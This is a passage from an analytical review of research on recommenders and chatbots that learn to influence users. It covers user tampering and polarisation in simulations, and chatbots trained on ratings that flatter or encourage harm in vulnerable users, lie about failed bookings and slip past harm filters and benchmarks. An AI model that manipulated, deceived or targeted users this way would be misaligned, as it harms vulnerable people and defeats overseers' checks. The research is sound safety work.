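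Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 such users. They paired each one with the most similar other user and measured overlap, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender, which ranks items by their true value to the user. When they trained a recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained it at every step on the choices users made when shown its lists, overlap kept growing past the ideal level, without a matching gain in value to the users. This happened with every kind of recommender they tried except random ones. The users who got the least value also tended to become the most similar to the user they were paired with.

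Someone with only the click records from that simulation could easily conclude that the recommender had made people's tastes more alike. The news environment avoids this problem because the researchers can observe the simulated readers' interests directly.

### The news environment

Krueger and colleagues simulate 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. The squares of a user type's 10 interests always add up to 1.

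1. A user arrives. The probability that the user is of type x is proportional to e^g(x).
2. The recommender sees the user's type and puts an article of some type r in the top position.
3. The user clicks an article. The probability that it is of type y is proportional to e^W(x, y).
4. The loyalty of type x changes by 0.03 × W(x, r), so it rises if these users are interested in the top article and falls if their interest is negative.
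5. The interest W(x, r) rises by 0.003. All ten interests of type x are then rescaled so that their squares again add up to 1.

Step 4 produces covariate shift. Step 5, which is based on the fake-news experiments mentioned earlier, produces concept shift.

For example, a user type might have an interest of 0.6 in topic A, 0.8 in topic B and 0 in the other eight topics. If all ten user types have a loyalty of 0, each makes up a tenth of the visits. When the recommender shows this user topic A, the type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 and its interest in A rises to 0.603. Rescaling then divides every interest by √(0.603² + 0.8²), or about 1.0018, which leaves interest in A at 0.602 and interest in B at 0.799. The table continues the calculation for a recommender that shows this type only topic A, assuming for simplicity that the other nine loyalties stay at 0.

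| Times shown topic A | Loyalty | Share of all visits | Interest in A | Interest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 10.2% | 0.602 | 0.799 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 46% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 12.9 | over 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.22 |

This type began with a preference for B and ends up interested almost only in A, although none of the rules lowers interest in B directly. Interest in B falls only because the interests are rescaled to a fixed total, so a rise in A reduces B's share. The user base changes sooner than the interests do. After 100 showings, this type already makes up nearly half of all visits, while its interest in A has moved less than half the way from its starting value to 1. The process also reinforces itself, because a type that visits more often gets more recommendations and so has more chances to gain loyalty.

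Under these rules, the top article affects only later visits and interests, not the click that immediately follows it. A learner that took only the current click into account would therefore gain nothing by choosing one top article over another. The benefits of changing the readers come later. If a single type makes up nearly all the visits, the learner has only that type to predict, and if each type's interests concentrate on one topic, its clicks become less random.

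Each recommender is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict what the current user will click. It draws the top article at random according to its own predictions, so a confident network keeps showing the same topic. In each trial, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 of these networks side by side, each with its own copy of the readers. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, in pairs that used the same random numbers. PBT only copied the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones every 10 steps, and did not adjust learning rates.

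### What selection added

With PBT, the networks became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. Readers' interests and the user base also shifted faster, and interests moved further over the whole run. Krueger and colleagues measured the change in a type's interests by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and current interests. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and would be about 0.24 after the 500 showings in the table. They measured the change in the user base by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

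The total change in the user base can differ less between runs with and without PBT, because the user base usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps, leaving no other users to drive away. Krueger and colleagues continued the simulation past this point to check that the extra shift under PBT did not disappear later.

These results alone don't establish that selection rewarded the shift. PBT also makes better predictors, and in this environment better predictors cause more drift even if nothing rewards them for it. An accurate network shows each type its favorite topic more often, and every showing raises interest in that topic. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which reused the environment to test a different training objective, reports some drift even under a completely random policy and attributes faster drift to accurate policies showing the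 same topic more often. PBT might therefore increase drift by speeding up learning, much as the perfectly informed recommender of Jiang and colleagues produced faster drift than the random one.

### Comparing networks at equal accuracy

To test whether drift is only a by-product of good prediction, Krueger and colleagues plotted the amount of shift against accuracy. If it is, two networks that predict equally well should change their readers about equally. If the one trained with PBT changes its readers more, something other than accuracy must explain the difference, and selection for influence is the obvious candidate.

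Above 60 percent accuracy, the networks trained with PBT caused more of both kinds of shift than equally accurate networks trained without it. Below 60 percent, PBT was associated with less shift than the baseline. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong networks can detect the incentive that PBT reveals. This fits their distinction between revealed and pursued incentives.

Timing could also explain the pattern, because drift builds up over time and the plots average over all time steps. A network trained with PBT passes quickly through the low accuracies, when its readers have hardly changed, and then spends most of the run at high accuracy while they continue to change. A baseline network takes longer to reach the same accuracy, so its readers drift further while it is still predicting badly. This could produce less shift for PBT at low accuracy and more at high accuracy,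 even if selection favored only good prediction. Comparing networks that are equally accurate after the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations.

Accuracy is also partly a result of the shift, because changed readers are easier to predict. Matching networks on accuracy can therefore pair a skilled network that has changed its readers little with a less skilled one that has changed them more. This difference is expected if PBT rewards influence, but it means that the gap at, say, 70 percent accuracy doesn't measure how much drift PBT would add to a given network. The unit tests are better evidence that selection can reward influence, because in them the plain learners move away from the influential behavior unless selection brings it back. The news environment shows only that PBT is associated with larger shifts in a setting closer to a recommender's.

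### What the result depends on

Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift is built into this environment, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. A reader's interest in a topic rises every time the recommender puts it on top, whether or not the reader clicks. Readers don't get bored, hear about topics elsewhere, or return to their old interests when the recommendations stop. The simulation can therefore compare training methods on readers who are sure to change, but it can't estimate how much real readers would change.

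The choice of drift rule matters a good deal. Krueger and colleagues' readers can come to love any topic, but Dean and Morgenstern's users move away from items they dislike, so a recommender cannot turn them toward a topic by repeating it unless they already lean that way. Dean and Morgenstern also point to evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which would counteract drift. If readers tire in this way, as with a negative δ in Jiang and colleagues' model, repeating a topic would eventually make clicks on it less likely, and a network would gain much less from narrowing its readers' interests.

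Krueger and colleagues also varied the two rates of change and the initial user base. Their results broadly held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. The standard settings satisfy both conditions, with initial loyalties close to 0 and rates of 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests. The two rates enter different formulas, so the ratio of ten to one doesn't mean that the user base changes ten times as fast as interests do. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests must change slowly because a change in what a type of user likes makes a network's existing predictions wrong, whereas a change in who visits does not. On this account, if interests change too abruptly, the networks are still correcting their predictions, and selection has little chance to favor those that benefit from the change. An established news site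 might not meet the first condition, because its audience is already lopsided, and the simulation doesn't test whether real readers' loyalty changes faster than their interests.

The published equations also seem incomplete. If the squares of ten interests add up to 1, the click rule in step 3 gives even a type's favorite topic a click probability of at most about 24 percent, so no network could predict the clicked article correctly 60 percent of the time. The code may have scaled up the interests before computing clicks, or accuracy may have meant something else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives a different rule for its version, in which the user clicks the recommended article with a probability equal to the user's interest in it. That rule would allow much higher accuracy, but it would also let the recommendation affect the current click, so even a myopic learner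 would have an incentive to favor one top article over another.

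## Recommenders trained on long-run engagement

Long-horizon training can directly reward a recommender for changing its users, whereas in the news simulation only selection could do so. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) studied this problem in a system that recommends news and social media posts. They were worried about *user tampering*, in which a recommender raises its long-run reward by using recommendations to change the user's preferences. They drew a causal diagram of the system to see whether training could reward tampering, then trained a simple recommender on simulated users to see whether it would learn to tamper.

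### Why hidden preferences belong in the diagram

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some *state*, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the learner's action. For a recommender, the action is the article it shows and the state is the system's record of the user. Evans and Kasirzadeh require this record to include the user's responses to recent recommendations. The reason for using reinforcement learning is to find sequences of articles that lead to more clicks later, and the learner could not find them without those responses.

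Two users with the same record can respond differently to the same recommendation. Evans and Kasirzadeh imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Each has seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all three, so the system may hold identical records for them. Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click it. The state (the user's record) and the action (the recommended article) are the same for both students, but the probabilities of the next state differ. Evans and Kasirzadeh account for this difference by adding a hidden variable for the user's preferences, opinions and interests.

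They then draw the result as a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of a decision problem. Squares represent decisions, circles chance variables and diamonds rewards. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the learner has when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed these diagrams into a tool for predicting which parts of its environment a trained system stands to gain from influencing. In one of its examples, the posts a recommender shows affect a user's opinion, and the posts and the opinion together determine the clicks.

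In Evans and Kasirzadeh's diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward directly. The user responds, the response enters the record, and the reward depends on how the record has changed. A recommendation can also lead to reward by affecting the user's preferences. Today's recommendation affects tomorrow's preferences, which affect whether the user clicks tomorrow's article, and that click produces tomorrow's reward. This second path remains when the reward is based on other signs of engagement, such as reading time.

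The story of Alice and Bob supports only the part of the path from hidden preferences to clicks. To support the part from recommendations to preferences, Evans and Kasirzadeh rely on the general observation that what people read changes what interests them. They make no claim about the size or direction of this effect.

### From a causal path to an incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by means of a hypothetical change. Let the learner make its best decision, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the expected reward then differs from what the best decision normally earns, and this is true of every best decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

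E[U with X as under d | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where U is the total reward and o is what the learner observes before deciding.

In the earlier two-item example, the user clicks A with probability 0.5, and showing B once raises its click probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the recommender will show B tomorrow whatever it shows today. Its best choice today is B, for an expected total of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks. If it showed B today but the user's taste tomorrow were what it would have been after seeing A, the total would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Because the two totals differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

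An incentive in this sense does not necessarily change what the recommender does. If seeing B raised its click probability only to 0.45, the best choice today would be A, for 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 clicks. If the user somehow acquired the taste that B produces, showing A today would get 0.95 clicks. The totals differ, so the incentive exists, but the gain of 0.05 is smaller than the 0.1 clicks lost by showing B.

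Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. An arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The theory covers a single decision, but it can be applied to a recommender that makes many decisions by treating the choice of the whole policy as one.

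A myopic learner's actions have no path through users' preferences to a reward it is trained to maximize. An outer loop such as population-based training may add such a path, but it would not appear in a diagram of the learner alone.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering *learnable* if, at some step, the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences, which requires that it can influence them and that some particular influence would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. Learnable and exploited tampering correspond roughly to Krueger and colleagues' revealed and pursued incentives.

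Neither definition requires the change to be bad for the user. Evans and Kasirzadeh give the example of a recommender that learns to show posts about a certain singer to people with no interest in her, because some of them become fans and then click on everything about her. This would count as tampering, though many of those people might be glad of the recommendation. The definitions do avoid treating every change in preferences as manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify as a mistake in earlier work on recommenders.

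The definition of exploitation still covers even the myopic learner that found B by chance while exploring, although its training never rewarded it for changing users. That learner counts because it would have gone back to A if B had left the user unchanged. Chance differences between training runs could also meet the definition by producing a different recommendation in some rarely visited state. A stricter test would check whether the recommender gives up immediate reward to change the user.

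Evans and Kasirzadeh argue from their diagram that media recommenders built entirely with reinforcement learning will almost unavoidably be able to learn tampering. Commercial platforms, they say, will always reward some observable sign of engagement, and a learner that plans ahead must have a record of how users responded. Recommendations affect users' preferences, which in turn affect that record. They conclude that a designer could prevent tampering from being learnable only by giving up either engagement as the reward or the long horizon.

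The diagram alone does not support the last step of this argument. An instrumental goal exists only if changing the user would increase clicks, which depends on how much people change and how much more they click afterward. If a recommender could shift its users' tastes but the new tastes brought no more clicks than the old ones, the diagram would be the same, but training would not favor shifting them. The argument does show that a designer cannot rule out tampering from the structure of the system alone.

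### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Reward tampering happens when a learner interferes with the process that produces its rewards. Everitt and colleagues suggested that a social media algorithm that influences its users' emotions to get more likes might already be doing this. In their illustration, an agent on a grid should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles reverses the reward for rocks or diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximizing learner uses the tiles to make both rewarding, then collects both.

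Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that user tampering is different from tampering with the reward function. The recommender's reward function is code that gives one point per click, both before and after the user changes. The user is part of the environment, and their preferences determine how the environment responds to a recommendation. In Markov decision process terms, the recommender tampers with the transition function.

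This difference matters because Everitt and colleagues had proposed several ways to remove the incentive for reward tampering. In one, the agent judges all future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function. A recommender's reward function never changes, so this method doesn't remove the incentive to polarize a user to get more clicks.

Another remedy, *direct learning*, treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback cannot change the intended reward function, so the agent gains only by making the feedback more informative. But a user's preferences are not fixed, since recommendations can change them.

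Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that uses the reward function that would have resulted from following a fixed, safe policy. In the rocks and diamonds example, this is the reward function as the user would have corrected it without the agent's interference. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, the safe policy would lead to the same reward function, so the changed user would still supply the extra clicks.

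Evans and Kasirzadeh trace the difficulty to an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call *privacy*, under which the variable being protected cannot directly affect the next state. A user's preferences do affect the next state, because they determine the clicks that the system records. Removing this effect would mean removing the record of clicks, and with it the reason for using reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues had warned that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings.

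The distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the reward function, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge for their own definition. Someone who considers the user's verdict on each article the real reward function could reasonably call user tampering a kind of reward tampering. The existing remedies would still fail, because the arrow from preferences to clicks would remain. Other related methods might still work, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes one that leaves the path through preferences out of the training objective.

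### The simulation

Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it chooses an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts about 97 percent as much as the first. Three probabilities, which the recommender cannot observe, describe the user's preferences.

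| User | Clicks left-wing article | Clicks centrist article | Clicks right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users on the left or right become more polarized when they see an article from the other side, whether or not they click it. Each time, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking articles from their own side by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. It caps this probability at 0.75 because Evans and Kasirzadeh thought it unrealistic for users to click everything from their own side. Articles from their own side or the center don't change their preferences, and the centrist user's preferences never change.

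The recommender's state is six numbers that count the articles it has shown from each source and the user's clicks on them. It learns by Q-learning, with separate estimates for each state, and was trained on users drawn at random from the five types. Evans and Kasirzadeh then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type and recorded how often it chose each source at each step.

For about the first quarter of the episode, the policy mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses helped distinguish one type of user from another. For about the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they were by then more likely to click. The policy did the reverse with right-wing users.

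With the centrist user, the policy had no phase of opposing articles and chose sources roughly in proportion to the user's initial preferences. This is a useful control because the recommender had the same training and reward but could not gain reward by tampering with this user. The result suggests that the middle phase depends on the polarization rule and is not just a habit from training.

Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested the policy on four types of user that were absent from training. Two were more extreme, clicking articles from their own side with probability 0.5 and all others with probability 0.05. The other two had little interest in centrist articles. The same three phases appeared. These users started with different preferences but changed by the same rule, so the result doesn't show that the policy would generalize to people who change in some other way.

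### When the early losses pay off

The polarization rule lets us calculate how much the recommender can gain. Suppose it has already identified a user as strong-left. Showing this user one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1), but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 5.5 percent of 0.4, or 0.022. The recommender makes up for this loss only if at least 14 left-wing articles follow, since 14 × 0.022 is just over 0.3. For a moderate-left user, who clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.3, it takes 13.

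The next table shows what happens if the recommender uses the first several of its 30 recommendations for right-wing articles and the rest for left-wing ones. The calculations use the average factor of 1.055 and ignore the slight discounting.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Chance of clicking a left-wing article afterward | Expected clicks in 30 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
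| 5 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 14.7 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 12.8 |

Showing 11 right-wing articles before switching is best, yielding about 14.8 expected clicks. With 10, the recommender is 3 expected clicks behind when it switches. It then gains about 0.28 expected clicks on each left-wing article and makes up the loss on the eleventh, which is the twenty-first recommendation overall. Showing 15 is too many because the click probability has reached its cap and too few recommendations remain to benefit from it.

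In the experiment, the recommender first has to find out who the user is. If that takes 8 recommendations, 22 remain, and the best plan is to show 7 right-wing articles followed by 15 left-wing ones. This closely matches the phases that Evans and Kasirzadeh observed. But the plan gets only about 9.4 clicks in those 22 recommendations, 7 percent more than the 8.8 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

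The gain is also sensitive to the numbers in the rule. With only 14 recommendations left, showing right-wing articles to a strong-left user would never produce a net gain. Even with all 30 left, it would produce no net gain if each one raised the click probability by less than about 2.6 percent on average. Evans and Kasirzadeh's average of 5.5 percent is about twice that threshold, but they chose it for the simulation instead of measuring it.

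### How much the experiment establishes

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then always chooses the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar number of clicks, partly because the gain from tampering is small. They see this as a reason for more concern, because several rounds of training all led to the tampering policy even though a policy that did not aim to tamper did about as well.

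A recommender that doesn't plan ahead gets nearly as much engagement, which suggests that a platform could give up tampering and lose little, at least in this simulation. This weakens the claim that only an unsafe recommender would be commercially viable. However, the baseline also polarizes its users. In 10 random recommendations, a left-wing user sees a little over three right-wing articles on average, which raises the chance of clicking left-wing ones by about a fifth. The comparison therefore shows that planned polarization produced little more engagement than accidental polarization. For a platform that wanted to avoid both, a recommender that never showed opposing articles would have been a better baseline.

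The strongest evidence of tampering is the middle phase. Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition calls for a comparison with the policy that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In this simulation, one could make that comparison by switching off the polarization rule and training again. The resulting policy probably wouldn't show mostly right-wing articles to a user it had already identified as strong left, since each one would lose 0.3 expected clicks without increasing later clicks. On a real platform the comparison would be much harder, because outside researchers rarely have access to the recommender, let alone to a version trained on users whose preferences it cannot affect.

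Evans and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out deep learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Large platforms would need it because they cannot store a separate value for every possible record. But a deep network might settle on a policy that doesn't tamper even when tampering would earn more. Basic Q-learning provably converges to the best policy if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next and the learner keeps visiting every state. A record of clicks doesn't meet the first condition, as the story of Alice and Bob shows, and the second is hard to meet because the six counts can take almost two million combinations. The match between the learned phases and the best plan calculated above is therefore better evidence than the proof that the recommender came close to the optimum.

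Much like the unit tests, the experiment therefore shows that a learner with enough training will act on an incentive to change its users if the designer builds one in. Evans and Kasirzadeh based the polarization rule on research finding that seeing political content from the other side can make people more polarized, and they call their version a significant simplification. The rule also assumes that more polarized people click more on articles from their own side, that the effect never wears off, and that users never leave, however many unwelcome articles they see. Carroll and colleagues instead use a learned model of user dynamics, so they can compare recommenders without setting such a rule by hand.

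### Deep reinforcement learning and simulated users

A master's thesis tested several of these assumptions. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gave each simulated user a political belief between −1 on the far left and 1 on the far right. The recommender chooses among seven categories of article, from far left to far right. An article moves the user's belief in proportion to

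d(1 − d²),

where d is the article's position minus the user's. If the two are less than 1 apart, the user moves toward the article, and if they are more than 1 apart, the user moves away. A user at −0.4 who sees an article at −0.3 therefore moves slightly to the right, while an article at 0.9 pushes the same user to the left. Several other factors scale the change. Users move more after they have clicked on more articles, for instance, and less as they approach an extreme. They may also leave the platform if they see too much that doesn't interest them.

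Sparr trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each category from the last 100 recommendations and the user's responses. It gained a point for every click and lost one if the user left. Users' beliefs gathered around −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the population was already concentrated. Extreme views became less common, and at the end no one was left on the far right. The average distance between users grew, however, so Sparr acknowledges that one could call the outcome more polarized.

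When Sparr rewarded the network only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, it instead pushed users to both ends of the scale. This shows that a deep network can learn to change simulated users when its reward requires it. But Sparr had chosen the outcome by setting that reward, so the result is weaker evidence that a recommender rewarded for ordinary clicks would learn the same strategy.

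Sparr explains the first result by saying that the network had no incentive to shift preferences. That is too strong, because recommendations can affect later clicks by changing users' beliefs in his simulation too. In his model, a user's chance of clicking depends on how close the article is to the user's belief and on how open-minded the user is. A moderate who sees moderate articles clicks about as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones, so polarizing users brings no general increase in clicks. The two simulations reach different results largely because Evans and Kasirzadeh's model instead assumes that polarized users click more.

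Sparr's simulation may still contain a smaller incentive to steer users. Articles within a category vary in their exact position, so a user whose belief lies in the middle of a category is the easiest to match, and steering users there could raise the click rate a little. But a hand-written recommender also gathered users into seven narrow groups, though it learned nothing about how users change. It watched their responses for 25 steps and then kept showing each of them the category they had clicked most. The clustering could therefore be a side effect of showing people what they like, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

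Researchers are still developing recommenders that plan for long-run engagement. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as an established approach that often relies on coarse feedback. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a language model to increase users' satisfaction over a session and keep them out of filter bubbles. It tests the method in KuaiSim, which simulates users whose state changes with past behavior, because testing on real users can be too expensive. Sessions last at most 20 interactions, so tampering would gain little under Evans and Kasirzadeh's rule. Even if the recommender identified a strong-left user from the start, the best plan would earn only about 8.3 clicks instead of 8.0. If identifying the user took six recommendations, tampering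 would gain nothing within the session. Changes in the user that lasted from one session to the next could restore the advantage, but only if the training objective counted clicks across sessions.

Language models could replace hand-written rules for how users respond. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses them to simulate the members of a social network and compares how different recommendation mechanisms affect polarization. The simulated users always view recommended posts and do not remember earlier posts or interactions. The study considers only single-step interactions and leaves repeated exposure to future work, so it cannot test a strategy like the one Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender learned, in which the recommender changes a user over several recommendations before it benefits. Its authors also consider it an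 open question how closely such simulated users resemble people.

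## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender had to give up clicks for several steps before it benefited from influencing a user. A chatbot can benefit much sooner, because it writes each reply for one person, who may immediately rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If flattery or false reassurance earns a better rating than honest advice, even a myopic learner has an incentive to provide it.

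The last stage of a chatbot's training usually rewards replies that people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These people are typically paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but companies also have reasons to use their customers' ratings, which are free, arrive continuously and reflect satisfaction with the product.

Suppose a user is trying to stop gambling. A chatbot could please him by telling him to go ahead and gamble, which exploits a weakness he already has. It could try to block his casino account, fail, and tell him it had succeeded, which games the rating because he is rating something that didn't happen. Or, over many conversations, it could make him want to gamble more, so that he rates its later encouragement more highly. The chatbot changes what he wants only in this last case, which Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering.

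### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

| Setting | Situation | What earns a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encouragement |
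| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Hiding the failure |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then enjoys it and rates later replies higher |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an ideology | Agreement |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. Another model, acting as the user, read the conversation and a description of what the user wanted, then rated the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. In the overspending conversations, for instance, a vulnerable user was described as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend." The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one.

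Training proceeded in rounds.

1. The current chatbot held conversations from 160 opening situations in each environment.
2. The rater scored them.
3. The top-scoring sixteenth counted as thumbs-up examples and the bottom-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Training ignored the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the first group and less likely to produce replies like the second.

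Conversations lasted one or two turns, so the horizon was very short. Williams and colleagues trained each chatbot until its ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest reward.

To measure harm, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score conversations from 1 to 10 on questions such as how harmful the chatbot's behavior was to the user. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and classified a conversation as problematic if it scored above 0.5. In the advice setting, they counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action.

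Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies. At first it rarely behaved harmfully, except in some conversations in the advice setting. Within a few rounds, harmful behavior appeared in all four settings, and it became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behavior in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

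The raters had instructions to like the wrong replies, and earlier safety training did not stop the chatbot from learning what they liked. Because the raters were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such replies. Training only had to reinforce small differences among the replies the chatbot already produced, and it had no special method of searching for manipulative ones.

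### Targeting 2 percent of users

In real therapy conversations, many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement in a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups, one that rewarded encouragement and one that rewarded advice against the habit. The chatbot received notes on each user, supposedly compiled from earlier conversations. These notes described users in the first group as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

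Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to do so with those users while still advising the others appropriately. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group became smaller.

Invented ratings can show why rarity offers so little protection. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

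| Chatbot's behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 7.90 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would give the chatbot a much lower rating, but encouraging only vulnerable users gives it a slightly higher rating than honesty does. When the chatbot is unsure about a user, encouragement has the higher expected rating if the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds one half. The chatbot needs some cue to tell vulnerable users from the rest, but the cue doesn't have to describe a weakness.

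Further experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, varied the cue that identified them. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the chatbot learned to treat users who liked red as vulnerable. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description made a safety-trained model more careful. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

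### Why average scores miss it

In the invented example, the company's average rating would rise by 0.12 points, which looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A chatbot that gave harmful advice in a random 2 percent of conversations would have the same harm rate as one that always gave it to the vulnerable 2 percent of users, but with the second chatbot those users would receive harmful advice every time they asked instead of about once in 50 conversations.

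Standard tests also often failed to detect the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on a benchmark for toxic language and two for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. One sycophancy benchmark checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of the training users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change. The test questions don't resemble a dependent patient's request for permission to gamble.

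The harmful behavior carried over to new topics and sometimes to other settings, so this result can't be explained by the behavior being confined to situations seen in training. A chatbot trained in the advice setting, for example, also lied about failed bookings.

Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and writing out its reasoning led it to advise against the harm in only one of their examples. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so reading it is not a reliable check either.

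### Safety data and filters

Companies would probably mix safety training into any training on user ratings, so Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets. The datasets contain pairs of replies, with the more helpful or less harmful one labeled. These data were not particularly effective, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training examples. In the therapy setting, they improved the models' scores on the benchmarks without reducing the harm, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

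One of these datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, may have been poorly suited to reducing sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of it, which found that agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other dataset, PKU SafeRLHF, did not help much more.

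The other remedy was to filter the conversations after each round, using GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a simple instruction to identify harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale on which anything above 2 was vetoed. A fourth version used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly the best.

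In the booking setting, the chatbot trained without a filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying about them and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed this, even though it had access to the fact that the booking had failed and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. Customers who decide not to travel may never learn that anything went wrong, whereas they would eventually discover a lie about a failed booking when they had no ticket.

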